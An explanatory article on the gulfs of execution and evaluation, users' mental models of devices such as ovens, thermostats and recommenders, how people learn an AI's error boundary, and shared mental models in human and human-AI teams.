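# The gulf of execution and shared mental models between people and automated systems

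## What are the gulfs of execution and evaluation?

In human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and other machines, the *gulf of execution* is the distance between what a person intends to do and the actions a system offers for doing it. For example, an oven's owner wants to put its clock back by an hour in October. The panel has four keys with small symbols on them, none of which obviously means "clock", and the owner cannot tell which key to press or for how long. The *gulf of evaluation* is the distance between what a system displays and the person's judgement of its state and of whether the action met the goal. If the owner tries some combination of keys and the digits flash and then stop at 17:00, the owner cannot tell whether that is the corrected time or the time at which the oven will switch itself off.

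The terms come from a group of cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, including Donald Norman, whose later books on design made them widely known. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) used the terms to explain why some computer programs feel easier to use than others. *Channels and Substrates* (2026), a paper on how people analyse data across many devices, reports that Norman's model is still central to textbooks. The model is useful largely because it separates two problems that people describe as "hard to use". A clearer label on a key helps an owner who does not know how to act, but not one who has acted and cannot tell what happened.

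### Seven stages of action

Norman's 1986 chapter *Cognitive Engineering* divides an action into seven stages. For the oven clock, they are as follows.

1. Establishing the goal: the clock should show the right time.
2. Forming the intention: the owner decides to change it with the keys on the panel, and not by cutting the power and starting afresh.
3. Specifying the action: hold the left-hand key for three seconds, then press minus until the hour drops by one.
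4. Executing the action: the fingers do this.
5. Perceiving the state of the system: the owner sees 17:00 and, beside it, a small lit bell.
6. Interpreting that state: the bell marks the timer, so these digits are a switch-off time.
7. Evaluating the outcome against the goal: the clock is still wrong.

Stages 2 to 4 cross the gulf of execution, from the person's goal to the machine. Stages 5 to 7 cross the gulf of evaluation on the way back. The goal lies in neither gulf, since the person starts from it and returns to it. The list is an approximation (people act from habit, start in the middle, or change the goal once they see the result), but it helps locate where an attempt went wrong. For example, an owner who overlooks the bell at stage 5 will conclude that the clock is right, even though their reasoning after that stage is sound.

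### Designer, user and system image

A person crosses either gulf by using a *mental model*, an internal account of how the system works that helps them explain and predict what it does. The oven's owner has one, which may be as simple as "the digits are the clock". Norman distinguished this *user's model* from the *design model*, which is the designer's own conception of the system, and the *system image*, which is everything about the system that its user can perceive, including displays, controls, behaviour and documentation.

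The oven's designer knows that one row of digits serves a clock and two timers, and that the plus and minus keys adjust whichever of them is active. The owner never meets the designer and can learn how the oven works only from the panel, the beeps, the way the oven heats or fails to heat, and the manual. Any part of the design model that these don't show can't reach the owner. The designer also has trouble noticing what is missing, because someone who already holds the design model uses it to interpret the panel, which then seems complete.

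Hutchins and colleagues therefore want a display to be more than legible. They say designers bridge the gulf of evaluation when the output gives the user a good conceptual model of the system in a form that is easy to perceive and interpret. Psychologists have studied in laboratory experiments how accurate the user's model must be before it helps.

### Semantic and articulatory distance

Hutchins and colleagues also divided each gulf into two distances. They treated anything a person does to a machine, such as typing a command, setting a switch or turning a steering wheel, as an expression in an *interface language*. The machine displays its response in an output language, which is often different and poorer. Every expression has a meaning and a physical form. *Semantic distance* is the gap between what the person has in mind and the meanings available in the language, and *articulatory distance*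 is the gap between a meaning and its physical form.

*Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits* (Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez, 1992) illustrates semantic distance on the execution side with a user who wants to delete every file whose name ends in "text". A computer such as the Macintosh of the time had no single expression for this, so the user had to break the task into many steps. The computer scientist Alan Perlis called the extreme of this condition the "Turing tar-pit", where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". On a machine that accepts only operations on bits, for example, the user must translate every goal into those operations.

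Articulatory distance on the execution side is the gap between what an action means and the form it takes. A Unix user can display a file's contents with one command, "cat", so the language does contain the right meaning. But nothing in the command's name suggests displaying a file, so the user has to learn the connection. Moving a cursor with a mouse involves hardly any articulatory distance because the gesture resembles its result.

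To illustrate the gulf of evaluation, Hutchins and colleagues imagine an operator who wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank. If a meter shows only the present level, the operator has to read it several times, remember the readings and work out the rate from them. That work is the semantic distance, and displaying the rate itself removes most of it. For articulatory distance, they compare a table of numbers with a moving graph of the same variable. Both carry the same information, but only the graph has a form that resembles change.

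Four of Norman's stages span these distances. In the gulf of execution, forming an intention spans the semantic distance, and specifying the action spans the articulatory distance. In the gulf of evaluation, interpreting the display spans the articulatory distance, and evaluating the outcome spans the semantic distance. The person interacts directly with the interface in two other stages, executing the action and perceiving the display.

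### Two ways to bridge a gulf

Either the designer moves the system towards the user, or the user learns the system's language.

The designer can supply commands and displays in the terms of the task, such as the rate of flow in the tank. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces generality, because a language built around one set of tasks makes those easy but may make others impossible. If the designer adds more commands to cover other tasks, the language grows large. They point to the operating system UNIX and the programming language Lisp, whose users kept adding specialised operations, each close to somebody's intention, until not even the experts knew everything the systems contained.

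One way users bridge the gulf of execution is through practice. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word", finds that his fingers have typed "dw", and asks how anything could be more direct. They answer that the gulf is as wide as before and the expert has only become quick at crossing it. He now remembers the command instead of having to work it out, and he credits the system with a directness that comes from his own learning. If they are right, experienced users' testimony is weak evidence that an interface is good, which is a problem for organisations because they tend to consult those users.

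In the other, deeper form, users come to think about the task itself in the system's terms. This shortens the semantic distance by bringing the user's intentions closer to what the system can express. But a person who has adopted the system's way of dividing up a problem may stop forming intentions that fall outside it, without noticing the loss.

The width of a gulf also depends on the task. A piano is more direct than a violin for playing a single middle C, because it has one key for the note. But Hutchins and colleagues judge the violin more direct for playing a piece well, with vibrato and slight changes of pitch, because the pianist has no contact with the strings.

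### Measuring the gulf with a simulated operator

The account so far is qualitative. In *Towards demystification of direct manipulation*, Kieras, Meyer and Ballas (2001) tried to improve on this by using cognitive modelling to chart the gulf of execution. Direct manipulation is Ben Shneiderman's term for interfaces in which the objects of interest stay visible, the user acts on them physically, by pointing or dragging, and the effect shows at once. Kieras and colleagues begin by observing that so many psychological mechanisms interact in such an interface that intuition is a poor guide to how well people will perform with it.

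The data came from an experiment by Ballas and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. Twenty of the laboratory's staff, two of them licensed pilots, worked at a screen with two windows. In one window they tracked an enemy aircraft with a joystick. The other showed moving contacts (fighters, other aircraft and missile sites), which a simulated on-board computer coloured red for hostile, blue for neutral or amber for unknown. Participants only had to confirm the red and blue contacts, but they had to classify the amber ones by rule. For instance, an aeroplane with an airspeed of 800 was hostile, and one with an airspeed of 300 was neutral. The computer took over the contacts whenever the tracking grew difficult, and participants had to resume handling them as soon as the tracking became easier.

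Ballas and colleagues built four interfaces for the contacts. The display was either a radar-like map with symbols, which they assumed had low semantic distance, or a table of names and values, which they assumed had high semantic distance. People responded either on a keypad or by touching the screen, which was meant to give *engagement*, the sense of acting on the objects themselves. Five people used each interface. The researchers measured the *automation deficit*, which is how much more slowly a person responded to the first contact after resuming the task than to the seventh, about a minute later.

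The map with touchscreen produced almost no deficit, while the two mixed interfaces, map with keypad and table with touchscreen, both produced a clear one. Responses with the table and keypad, the most distant interface of the four, were slow both early and late, so its deficit was not the largest. The effect was statistically significant, though the strongest test rests on twelve people who came back four months later, an average of three per interface. The interface affected responses in the first few seconds after a handover, but across all responses Ballas and colleagues found no significant difference among the four in speed or accuracy.

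Kieras (2001) reports the length of that delay in *Computational Modeling of Multimodal I/O in Simulated Cockpits*, the final report of the wider project. In the version with the map and the keypad, the first keystroke came 1,312 milliseconds later for the first contact than for the matched seventh. To explain the delay, he and his colleagues used EPIC, a program that simulates human perception, thought and movement. The modeller gives EPIC a procedure for the task and a simulated screen, and EPIC generates a timed sequence of eye movements and keystrokes. In the simulation, most of the delay came from visual search. When the task resumed, the simulated operator had to look away from the tracking window and search a display it had not been watching, and the first contact it looked at might be the wrong one.

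If that explanation was correct, the deficit should vanish when only one contact needed attention after the handover, because there would be little to search. Ballas's group collected new data under that condition, and the deficit vanished.

A simulated operator's accuracy depends on the procedure that the modeller writes for it, but real people choose their own procedures. Kieras therefore built two models for each case, one using the fastest strategy that human limits allow and one using the slowest that still follows the task sensibly. Real performance should fall between them. Ordinary training will be enough if the slow model is fast enough for the job, but training can't fix the design if even the fast model is too slow. The 2001 paper used these paired models to compare two of the original experiment's interfaces, which differed in how far they supported direct manipulation.

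The gulf can therefore be measured in milliseconds, for a given task and range of strategies. This improves on "feels direct", but it seems to me to measure something narrower than Norman's gulf. Searching a display for the right contact is perceiving, which Norman lists under evaluation, so the 1,312 milliseconds cannot all belong to execution. A more serious problem is that the simulated operator has the correct procedure from the start. A simulated oven owner would already know which key to hold down, which is the knowledge the real owner lacks. An earlier attempt at formal modelling had a related problem. Karat, in *Evaluating User Interface Complexity*, modelled the knowledge that people need for a command language and for a direct manipulation system, but the models failed to predict how much better people did with the latter. He concluded that they failed because they neglected errors.

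### What the concept leaves vague

Neither gulf has an agreed unit of measurement. Hutchins and colleagues described directness as an impression, an "orienting notion" that nobody could quantify in itself, and they knew of no way to measure design tradeoffs. Ballas and colleagues designed their interfaces to have high or low distance, but afterwards could not say how much distance each one had. Any interface on which a person completes the task, including the table with the keypad, has in some sense bridged both gulfs. Researchers therefore use proxies such as response times, errors and ratings, which may not agree with one another.

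Later work has redrawn the boundaries of the two gulfs and added new ones. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026) adds a "gulf of abstraction" for the misalignment between the user's mental model and the way a system represents information. It moves forming the intention and evaluating the outcome into this new gulf, leaving the four stages nearest the machine in the original two. *A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy* (2026), which covers the skills people need to use interactive charts, argues that both of Norman's gulfs assume the user already has a goal, so it adds a gulf of goal formation. Others have proposed a gulf of envisioning for work with language models. It is hard to call any of these proposals mistaken, since no measurement would decide between them, and they are better read as suggestions about where to look for problems.

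Some failures don't fit any of the gulfs well. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen describes an error he has often made, dragging a file onto the backup icon when he meant to drag it to the Trash. He knew what he wanted to do and how to do it, but the two gestures begin almost identically, with a sweep towards the bottom right of the screen.

### Mode, automation and supervisory control

Norman's cycle describes one person using one interface, and most of the examples so far involve machines that do nothing until someone acts. Three more terms describe machines that act without being prompted.

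A *mode* is a system state that changes what an input does. The oven's minus key lowers the hour in one mode and shortens the cooking time in another, so a person who is wrong about the mode can specify and execute an action perfectly and still get an unwanted result.

*Automation* is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. In *supervisory control*, a person sets the goals and limits, a computer does the moment-to-moment controlling, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. A pilot who enters an altitude and lets the autopilot fly to it is a supervisor. Execution takes the pilot a few seconds at a dial, but evaluation can go on for hours, and most of what the pilot has to judge is the result of the autopilot's actions.

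In the experiment by Ballas and colleagues, activity on the display rose while the computer was handling the contacts, shortly before each return to manual control. In the debriefing, people who had used the map said they had noticed this. They also rated themselves as better able to anticipate the change and more aware of the situation when it came. People who had used the table had not noticed the rise, although both displays showed the same events at the same moments.

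## How do people form a model of a machine, and how accurate must it be?

The people with the map in Ballas's experiment learned something about the on-board computer by watching the screen. Users learn much of what they know about machines this way, and fill in the rest from advice, manuals and other machines that seem similar. Norman described the resulting mental models in a 1983 chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*. He distinguished them from *conceptual models*, which, according to the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models*, are tools that people devise to understand or teach a system.

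Norman found that people's own models are incomplete. The oven's owner may know that the oven has a timer but not that the timer cuts the heat, and so come back to a half-cooked dinner. People also have trouble *running* a model, or stepping through it to predict what will happen. An owner who knows that the clock is an hour fast, and that the oven switches off by that clock, may still misjudge when the heat will stop. Models are unstable because people forget the details of a system they haven't used for a while, so someone who sets the clock twice a year may have to work out how each time. Models also have no firm boundaries, so the owner may try a three-second press on the oven because it works on the microwave.

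People also take extra steps to avoid having to think. Norman called their models "unscientific" because people keep superstitious habits they know are unnecessary, such as pressing a calculator's clear key three times. He called the models parsimonious because people will do physical work to avoid planning. The oven's owner may turn off the power and set everything again instead of working out which key exits the timer. Both habits are reasonable as long as the extra action takes little effort.

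### A wrong model of the thermostat

A model can also be wrong about the basic mechanism and still serve its owner well. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two theories Americans held about their thermostats. In the *feedback theory*, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the set temperature. In the *valve theory*, the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives out, as a tap controls the flow of water. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct. The valve theory is wrong because the furnace runs at a constant rate and the thermostat can only turn it on or off.

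The clearest valve theorist in Kempton's study was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the thermostat dial to a car's gas pedal. He thought a house stayed at a steady temperature because the person at the dial had balanced the heat coming in against the heat escaping.

This theory leads people to good decisions in several situations. They turn up the heat when the weather gets colder, which is often right, since draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold even when the room with the thermostat is warm. They also correctly expect a lower setting to burn less fuel, though the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. Kempton even defended turning the dial up high on entering a cold house. A person's clothes and skin, and the walls around them, stay cold after the air has warmed, so briefly overheating the air may feel more comfortable.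 He supported this with a thought experiment and acknowledged that a full analysis would need measurements.

The valve theory wrongly predicts that a higher thermostat setting heats a house faster. The furnace produces heat at the same rate whether the dial is at 68°F or 85°F, so a cold house reaches 68°F equally soon. The higher setting only makes the furnace run longer, so anyone who forgets to turn it down wastes fuel. The theory also fails to predict that the thermostat will hold a temperature by itself, so people who believe it may keep making adjustments that the thermostat would have made for them. Princeton researchers recorded the thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses, and in one of them somebody changed the setting at least hourly during waking hours. Kempton attributed this to a valve theory, but he could not interview the residents and acknowledged that a household disagreement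 over the temperature would produce the same record.

The feedback theory can also mislead people. One informant's husband insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would use as much fuel warming the house up again. He understood the thermostat, but he had no theory of how a house loses heat. Kempton thought that converting everybody to the feedback theory might do more harm than good, because people could stop turning the heat down at night, and the savings they would lose were much larger than the waste from forgotten high settings. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British study, found inaccurate models of the whole heating system as well as of the thermostat by itself.

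Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. He based this estimate on limited evidence: five or more of his twelve main informants, a Welsh survey of residents in 38 houses, and answers from 43 students in Massachusetts.

The way people use a thermostat also doesn't reliably show how they think it works. Bill, one of Kempton's interviewees, thought a high setting would warm the house faster, but he considered this "sinful", so he sometimes set the dial to the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold, just as someone with a feedback theory would. During the interview, he worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten this theory and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as he had before.

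### What is worth knowing about a device

Bill had never needed to repair his furnace or make it work with a part missing. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether knowing how a machine works inside helps in those situations. Their device was a panel with a power switch, a selector, two push buttons and four lights, and the task was to make one light flash. Forty people learned ten procedures for it, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

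Half the participants first learned a *device model*, an account of how the device works inside. They read that the panel controlled the phasers (ray guns) on the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster to a main and a secondary accumulator, and the selector determined which accumulator fed the phasers. They studied a diagram of this system and had to answer every quiz question correctly before going on. The other half learned the procedures by rote. Both groups then had identical training.

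The model group learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, against 270 for the rote group. Over three later tests, the model group carried out 80 per cent of the procedures correctly, against 67 per cent, and worked faster. The researchers had deliberately made some procedures longer than necessary, and a week later the model group took an available short cut 48 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for the rote group. But the device model took 19 minutes to learn and saved only about 13 minutes of training, so someone who needed only to learn the ten procedures once would have finished sooner by rote.

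The model group did worse in one respect, failing to press the firing button at all about 49 times, compared with 15 in the rote group, because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work. People who can reason about a machine may rely on their reasoning instead of running a simple trial that would correct it.

Most people in both groups responded wrongly to one malfunction. The main accumulator's light was on but the phasers would not fire, which meant that the phasers had failed and switching to the secondary accumulator could not help. Even so, 80 per cent of the model group and 90 per cent of the rote group tried it. Kieras and Bovair think people had merged the malfunction procedures into a single routine of always trying the other accumulator. This is another example of the parsimony Norman described, here in people who had just passed a test on how the device worked.

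In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. The five with the device model needed 7.4 actions on average for their first success, when the minimum was seven. Of the five without it, four took an average of 26 actions and one took 14. These five tried combinations more or less systematically, but some adopted false rules such as "second in a row won't work", and some suspected the experimenters of tricking them. By their third run through the malfunctions, however, they needed no more actions than the model group had needed on its second run. They learned by trial and error, on a device that showed at once whether an attempt had worked.

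The device model included a story that may have motivated people, an explanation of some general principles, and information about which control sat on which power path. Any of these might have helped. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, tested them separately with thirty new participants. Some received an account of the control paths that left out the *Star Trek* story, gave the parts bland names like "pulser", and didn't say what they were for. Others received a story of similar length about antimatter and dilithium crystals, which explained the principles of the phaser but not what the controls were connected to.

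| What people had learned | Average actions to work out a procedure |
|---|---|
| Control paths, with the story | 6.3 |
| Control paths, without the story | 6.3 |
| Story and principles only | 17.7 |
| Neither | 24.3 |

The useful knowledge was therefore which control affects which part, and that power flows along the connections. The story and the principles had no statistically significant effect, but the last two groups had only five people each, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

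Kieras and Bovair concluded that a device model helps only when users need to infer what to do and can infer it from the model. People can use a telephone without knowing anything about the switching network, because dialling is simple and the steps are obvious. A device model is worth teaching when people will have to deal with faults, pursue unfamiliar goals or carry out procedures they have half forgotten.

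### Teaching people how a recommender works

The panel behaved the same way for everyone, and its designers could draw all of it in one diagram. A system that learns from its user has no fixed behaviour. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) asked whether ordinary people could still learn how such a system makes decisions, and whether doing so would help them. They built an internet radio service that chose songs and let listeners correct it, for instance by rating a song or asking it to prefer a certain style.

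All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson in using the service. About half had another 15 minutes on how it chose the music. They learned, for example, that it treated artists as similar if people described them in similar words, and that it gave more weight to distinctive words. Someone who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer the station better than "oldies". Everyone then used the service at home and returned on the fifth day.

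The researchers measured the *soundness*, or accuracy, of each person's model with six questions about which action would best achieve a stated goal, weighting the answers by confidence. The taught group scored higher on the first day and was still ahead on the fifth. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so several days of use had not made up for the missing lesson. But the untaught group's confidence in its understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the taught group's. People who found the phaser procedures by trial and error could see whether a light flashed, but a listener who asks for livelier music and gets a dull song can't easily tell what went wrong.

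The evidence that a sounder model led to better results is weak. Soundness did not predict how satisfied people were with their playlists, or whether they thought adjusting the service was worth the effort. People whose models improved over the five days were more likely to find the effort worthwhile, but improvement accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation. The link between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed statistical significance, though the paper's abstract presents it as significant. The study also had no correct playlist to compare people's playlists with, and some people were unhappy because the library lacked the music they wanted.

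### Learning where an AI makes mistakes

When an AI system gives advice, such as a diagnosis, the person's main decision is whether to accept it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that this requires a model of the AI's *error boundary*, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. People can learn this boundary without knowing how the AI works, provided they find out afterwards whether its advice was correct.

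Bansal and colleagues had people work with an AI in a game and identified three properties that affect how well people learn the boundary between what the AI gets right and what it gets wrong. One is *parsimony*, meaning how simply the boundary can be described. If the AI is wrong only about blue squares, the person has one rule to learn, and every mistake is an example of it. If the AI is also wrong about small red circles and large green triangles, the person must learn three rules and sees fewer examples of each.

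Another property is *stochasticity*, or randomness. Suppose the AI is wrong about seven blue squares in ten. Because it is right about the other three, a person may abandon the rule that it gets blue squares wrong, though the rule mostly holds. A person who keeps to the rule will sometimes reject good advice.

The last is the *dimensionality* of the task, the number of features on which cases differ. If objects have three features with two values each, there are 26 rules like "blue and square", because a rule can require either value of a feature or ignore it. With six features there are 728.

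An AI that makes slightly more errors may therefore be the better partner if its errors are easier to predict. It is uncertain how far this holds outside such games. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has compared the effects of different patterns of error.

### How a more accurate AI can make the team worse

A person's model of the error boundary also goes out of date when the developer updates the AI. Suppose a person and an AI inspect 100 objects, 20 of them blue squares. The AI gets every blue square wrong and everything else right. The person has learned this, so they accept its advice on the other 80 objects and judge the blue squares themselves. They get 18 of the 20 blue squares right, so together they and the AI score 98 out of 100.

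The developer then releases one of two updates, each of which raises the AI's own accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. Update A corrects the large blue squares, leaving errors only on the ten small ones. Update B corrects all the blue squares but introduces errors on ten red circles that the old version got right.

| | AI alone | Team, just after the update | Team, once the person has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
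| Old version | 80 | – | 98 |
| Update A | 90 | 98 | 99 |
| Update B | 90 | 88 | 99 |

After update B, the person keeps checking blue squares, which no longer need it, and accepts ten wrong answers about red circles. The team loses ten points even though the AI has gained ten. The only drawback of update A is some unnecessary checking, because every remaining error is among the cases the person already checks.

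*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports that updates to an AI improved the team's performance when they introduced no new errors. Updates that did introduce new errors reduced performance, even though they made the AI more accurate. In these experiments the loss lasted only until people adapted, but a team may make serious mistakes in the meantime, and a developer who updates often may never give people time to adjust.

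Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors more heavily than old ones when they retrain the AI, though this usually lowers its accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the retraining to each user, and the benefits varied widely between users. Tailoring makes sense because a new error can't mislead someone who never meets that kind of case.

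### When is a model good enough?

Kempton judged the thermostat theories by how well they served the householder, and Kieras and Bovair judged a device model by whether the operator could infer the next step from it. Both suggest that a model is good enough when it predicts correctly in the situations where the operator must either act or decide to leave the machine alone. The model doesn't have to resemble an engineer's, or match a colleague's, which is what some studies of teams measure.

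By this standard, the valve theory is good enough for deciding whether to turn the heat down at night, and the husband's feedback theory is not. The reverse is true for deciding how high to set the dial to get the air in a cold house to 68°F soonest. So it makes little sense to call a model accurate or inaccurate without naming the decisions that depend on it.

The criterion also affects how to test people. Everyone in Kieras and Bovair's model group had answered every quiz question about the device correctly, yet most mishandled the fault in the phasers. A better test would present that fault and ask what to do next. Smooth everyday operation is also weak evidence of an adequate model, because someone who thinks a thermostat works like a valve and someone who thinks it works by feedback may use the dial identically for months. A pass can also become outdated when the system changes. A person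 who knew exactly when to overrule the old AI would fail the same test after update B.

The main difficulty is listing the situations. That is manageable for a panel with four controls, much harder for an aircraft, and probably impossible for a language model that accepts any request. An operator who knows how the controls connect to the parts can work out a response to a fault that nobody listed. But that response is a guess until the operator tries it, and Kieras and Bovair's model group sometimes gave up without pressing the button.

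## Can a person and a machine share a mental model?

Psychologists first used the idea of a shared mental model to explain teams of people. A *shared mental model* is compatible knowledge of the task and of each other that lets team members predict what the others will do. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, applied the idea to expert teams whose members coordinate without speaking. In an operating theatre, for example, a nurse may hold out a clamp before the surgeon asks for it. She knows the operation well enough to tell that a clamp comes next, and she knows that this surgeon takes instruments with the left hand.

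Knowledge can be compatible without being identical. The surgeon and the nurse each need to know enough about the other's part to expect what the other will do and when, but the nurse doesn't need to know how to place the clamp, nor the surgeon which tray it came from.

Cannon-Bowers and colleagues divided this knowledge into four models. *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) lists what each contains. The equipment model covers how the equipment works and how it is likely to fail. The task model covers procedures, strategies and likely contingencies. The team interaction model covers who does what and who passes information to whom, and the team model covers what each teammate knows, prefers and tends to do. According to *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, most research on work teams has examined only two kinds, models of the task and models of teamwork.

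The nurse and the surgeon could get the same result by talking, but that takes time. Lim and Klein (2006) report that theorists think similar mental models help people coordinate when time is short and they have little chance to communicate or debate.

### How researchers measure sharing

Researchers can't inspect a mental model directly, so they have to draw it out of people, which they call *elicitation*. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022) describes five types of method: watching people work, interviewing them, surveying them, recording traces of their behaviour such as eye movements, and using *conceptual methods*, in which people sort, map or rate the concepts involved in their job. Conceptual methods are the most common.

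All of these methods have weaknesses. Interviews, surveys and ratings rely on people's ability to report their own thinking. Watching people avoids that problem, but stress, workload and fatigue affect behaviour too. A researcher also learns only about what they thought to ask, and asking can change the person's mental model. As Andrews and colleagues point out, asking a driver "how fast can the car accelerate?" suggests that acceleration matters.

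An invented example shows how the scoring works. Ruth and Colin look after a water tank. A pump pushes water through an inlet valve into the tank, and an alarm sounds when the pump's motor overheats. Ruth and Colin both mistakenly believe the alarm means the tank is too full. A researcher asks Ruth, Colin and an engineer who knows the plant to rate how closely related each pair of concepts is, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (very closely related).

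| Pair | Ruth | Colin | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump and valve | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pump and water level | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Pump and alarm | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Valve and water level | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Valve and alarm | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Water level and alarm | 7 | 6 | 1 |

One measure of similarity is the correlation between two columns, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Every column here averages 4, so the researcher subtracts 4 from each rating. She then multiplies each of Ruth's six differences by Colin's matching difference and adds the products, which gives 25. The squares of Ruth's differences add up to 32 and the squares of Colin's to 22, so the correlation is 25 divided by the square root of 32 × 22, or 0.94. The same calculation gives −0.13 for Ruth and the engineer, and −0.19 for Colin and the engineer.

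Ruth and Colin's mental models match almost perfectly, but both are wrong. When the alarm sounds, Ruth closes the valve and Colin opens the drain without speaking to each other. The pump is now pushing against a closed valve, which makes it hotter. If Colin had held the engineer's model, he would have gone to stop the pump. Their response would have looked badly coordinated, but Ruth would have had a reason to ask him what he was doing.

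The score also depends on how the researcher calculates it. Ruth gave the same rating as the engineer for four of the six pairs, and her one false belief, about what sets off the alarm, produced the large differences in the other two. Yet her score of −0.13 makes her look almost wholly ignorant of the plant. Another method uses a program called Pathfinder, which turns the ratings into a network and drops the direct link between two concepts when a chain of stronger links joins them. Ruth and Colin then have identical networks, in which the water level connects to the pump, the valve and the alarm. In the engineer's network, the alarm connects to the pump instead of to the water level. If the researcher divides the number of links two networks share by the number that appear in either, Ruth and Colin score 1 with each other and 0.5 with the engineer.

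### How much sharing helps teams of people

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, studied 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions together in a combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student rated pairs of concepts, as Ruth and Colin did, and a network program scored how similar the partners' models were, with separate scores for models of the task and of the team. Pairs with more similar models of either kind later worked together better and performed better. *Team process*, which is what members do together, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up, statistically accounted for the whole connection between similarity and performance. This fits the theory that similar models improve performance by helping people coordinate.

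*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies covering 1,511 teams. After correction for unreliable measurement, the similarity of team members' mental models had an average correlation of 0.22 with team process and 0.33 with performance. The correlation with performance corresponds to about 11 per cent of the variation in performance. It was fairly consistent, with an estimated range of 0.22 to 0.44 across 80 per cent of settings. The equivalent range for process was −0.06 to 0.50, so in some settings similarity may not help people work together at all.

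Part of that spread came from the method of elicitation.

| How researchers elicited the models | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of how related concepts are | 0.27 (6 studies) | 0.23 (9 studies) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3 studies) | 0.31 (6 studies) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5 studies) | 0.39 (6 studies) |
| Analysis of people's own descriptions | too few studies | 0.56 (2 studies) |

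DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concluded that similarity predicts process only when the measure captures how people organise their knowledge, which relatedness ratings do but questionnaires don't. They warned against fine comparisons between methods because several of the averages are based on very few studies, and the 0.56, for instance, comes from 47 teams.

The questionnaire results are hard to reconcile with the flight simulation. If similar models improve performance only by improving coordination, a measure that correlates with performance at 0.39 should show some correlation with process too. The questionnaires may partly measure how much people know. Two people who both know the right answers must agree, so a well-informed team will have similar models and will also do well, even if the agreement contributed nothing. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus left out studies that compared team members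 only with an expert, so their figures can't separate the benefit of agreeing from the benefit of being right.

### What sharing would require of a machine

Suppose the plant's owner replaces Colin with an automatic valve controller. Ruth now has to predict when the controller will close the valve, and the controller needs some estimate of what Ruth will do. If she opens the drain whenever the level is high, and the controller closes the valve at the same moment without allowing for the open drain, the tank may run too low.

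Andrews and colleagues base their account of human-AI teams on this two-way relationship, in which people form models of the team, including the AI, and the AI holds models of the team, including the people. They connect it with research on explainable AI, which tries to make a system's decisions intelligible and so helps people form their models. They also connect it with computational techniques for modelling a human teammate, which provide the AI's models. They found that researchers use inconsistent terms and lack effective ways to measure sharing between people and AI. One reason for this difficulty may be that the two kinds of model are hard to compare. In the tank example, the controller's model of the plant may consist of a few numbers and thresholds, so it makes little sense to ask how similar it is to Ruth's. It is easier to ask whether the two are compatible, meaning that each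 leads to correct expectations about the other.

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) start from what people need to act together, which is more than correct expectations. Participants must make a *Basic Compact*, an often unspoken agreement to work together, which includes correcting mistaken assumptions and warning the others before dropping out. They must be able to predict one another, and to direct one another as conditions change. They must maintain *common ground*, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let them understand each other's signals.

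Common ground takes continual effort. During an army exercise that some of the researchers watched, a critical event appeared on a large display shared by the whole staff. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his officers had noticed it, so he called him to check. Both men had access to the same information, but the commander also needed to know that the officer had taken it in. A shared display can support the process of understanding the current situation but can't replace it. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, treat this understanding as something a team builds from its shared models while it works.

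From these requirements Klein and colleagues derived ten things that an automated system would have to do to be a team player:

1. Enter into a Basic Compact, which includes accepting the joint goals and signalling when it can't do its part.
2. Model what the other participants intend and how they are getting on, including whether they are in trouble.
3. Be predictable, and predict the others.
4. Accept direction.
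5. Make its status and intentions obvious.
6. Observe and interpret the others' signals.
7. Negotiate goals when the situation changes.
8. Treat plans as provisional and work them out jointly.
9. Help direct attention to what matters, without flooding people with messages.
10. Help keep down the cost of coordinating.

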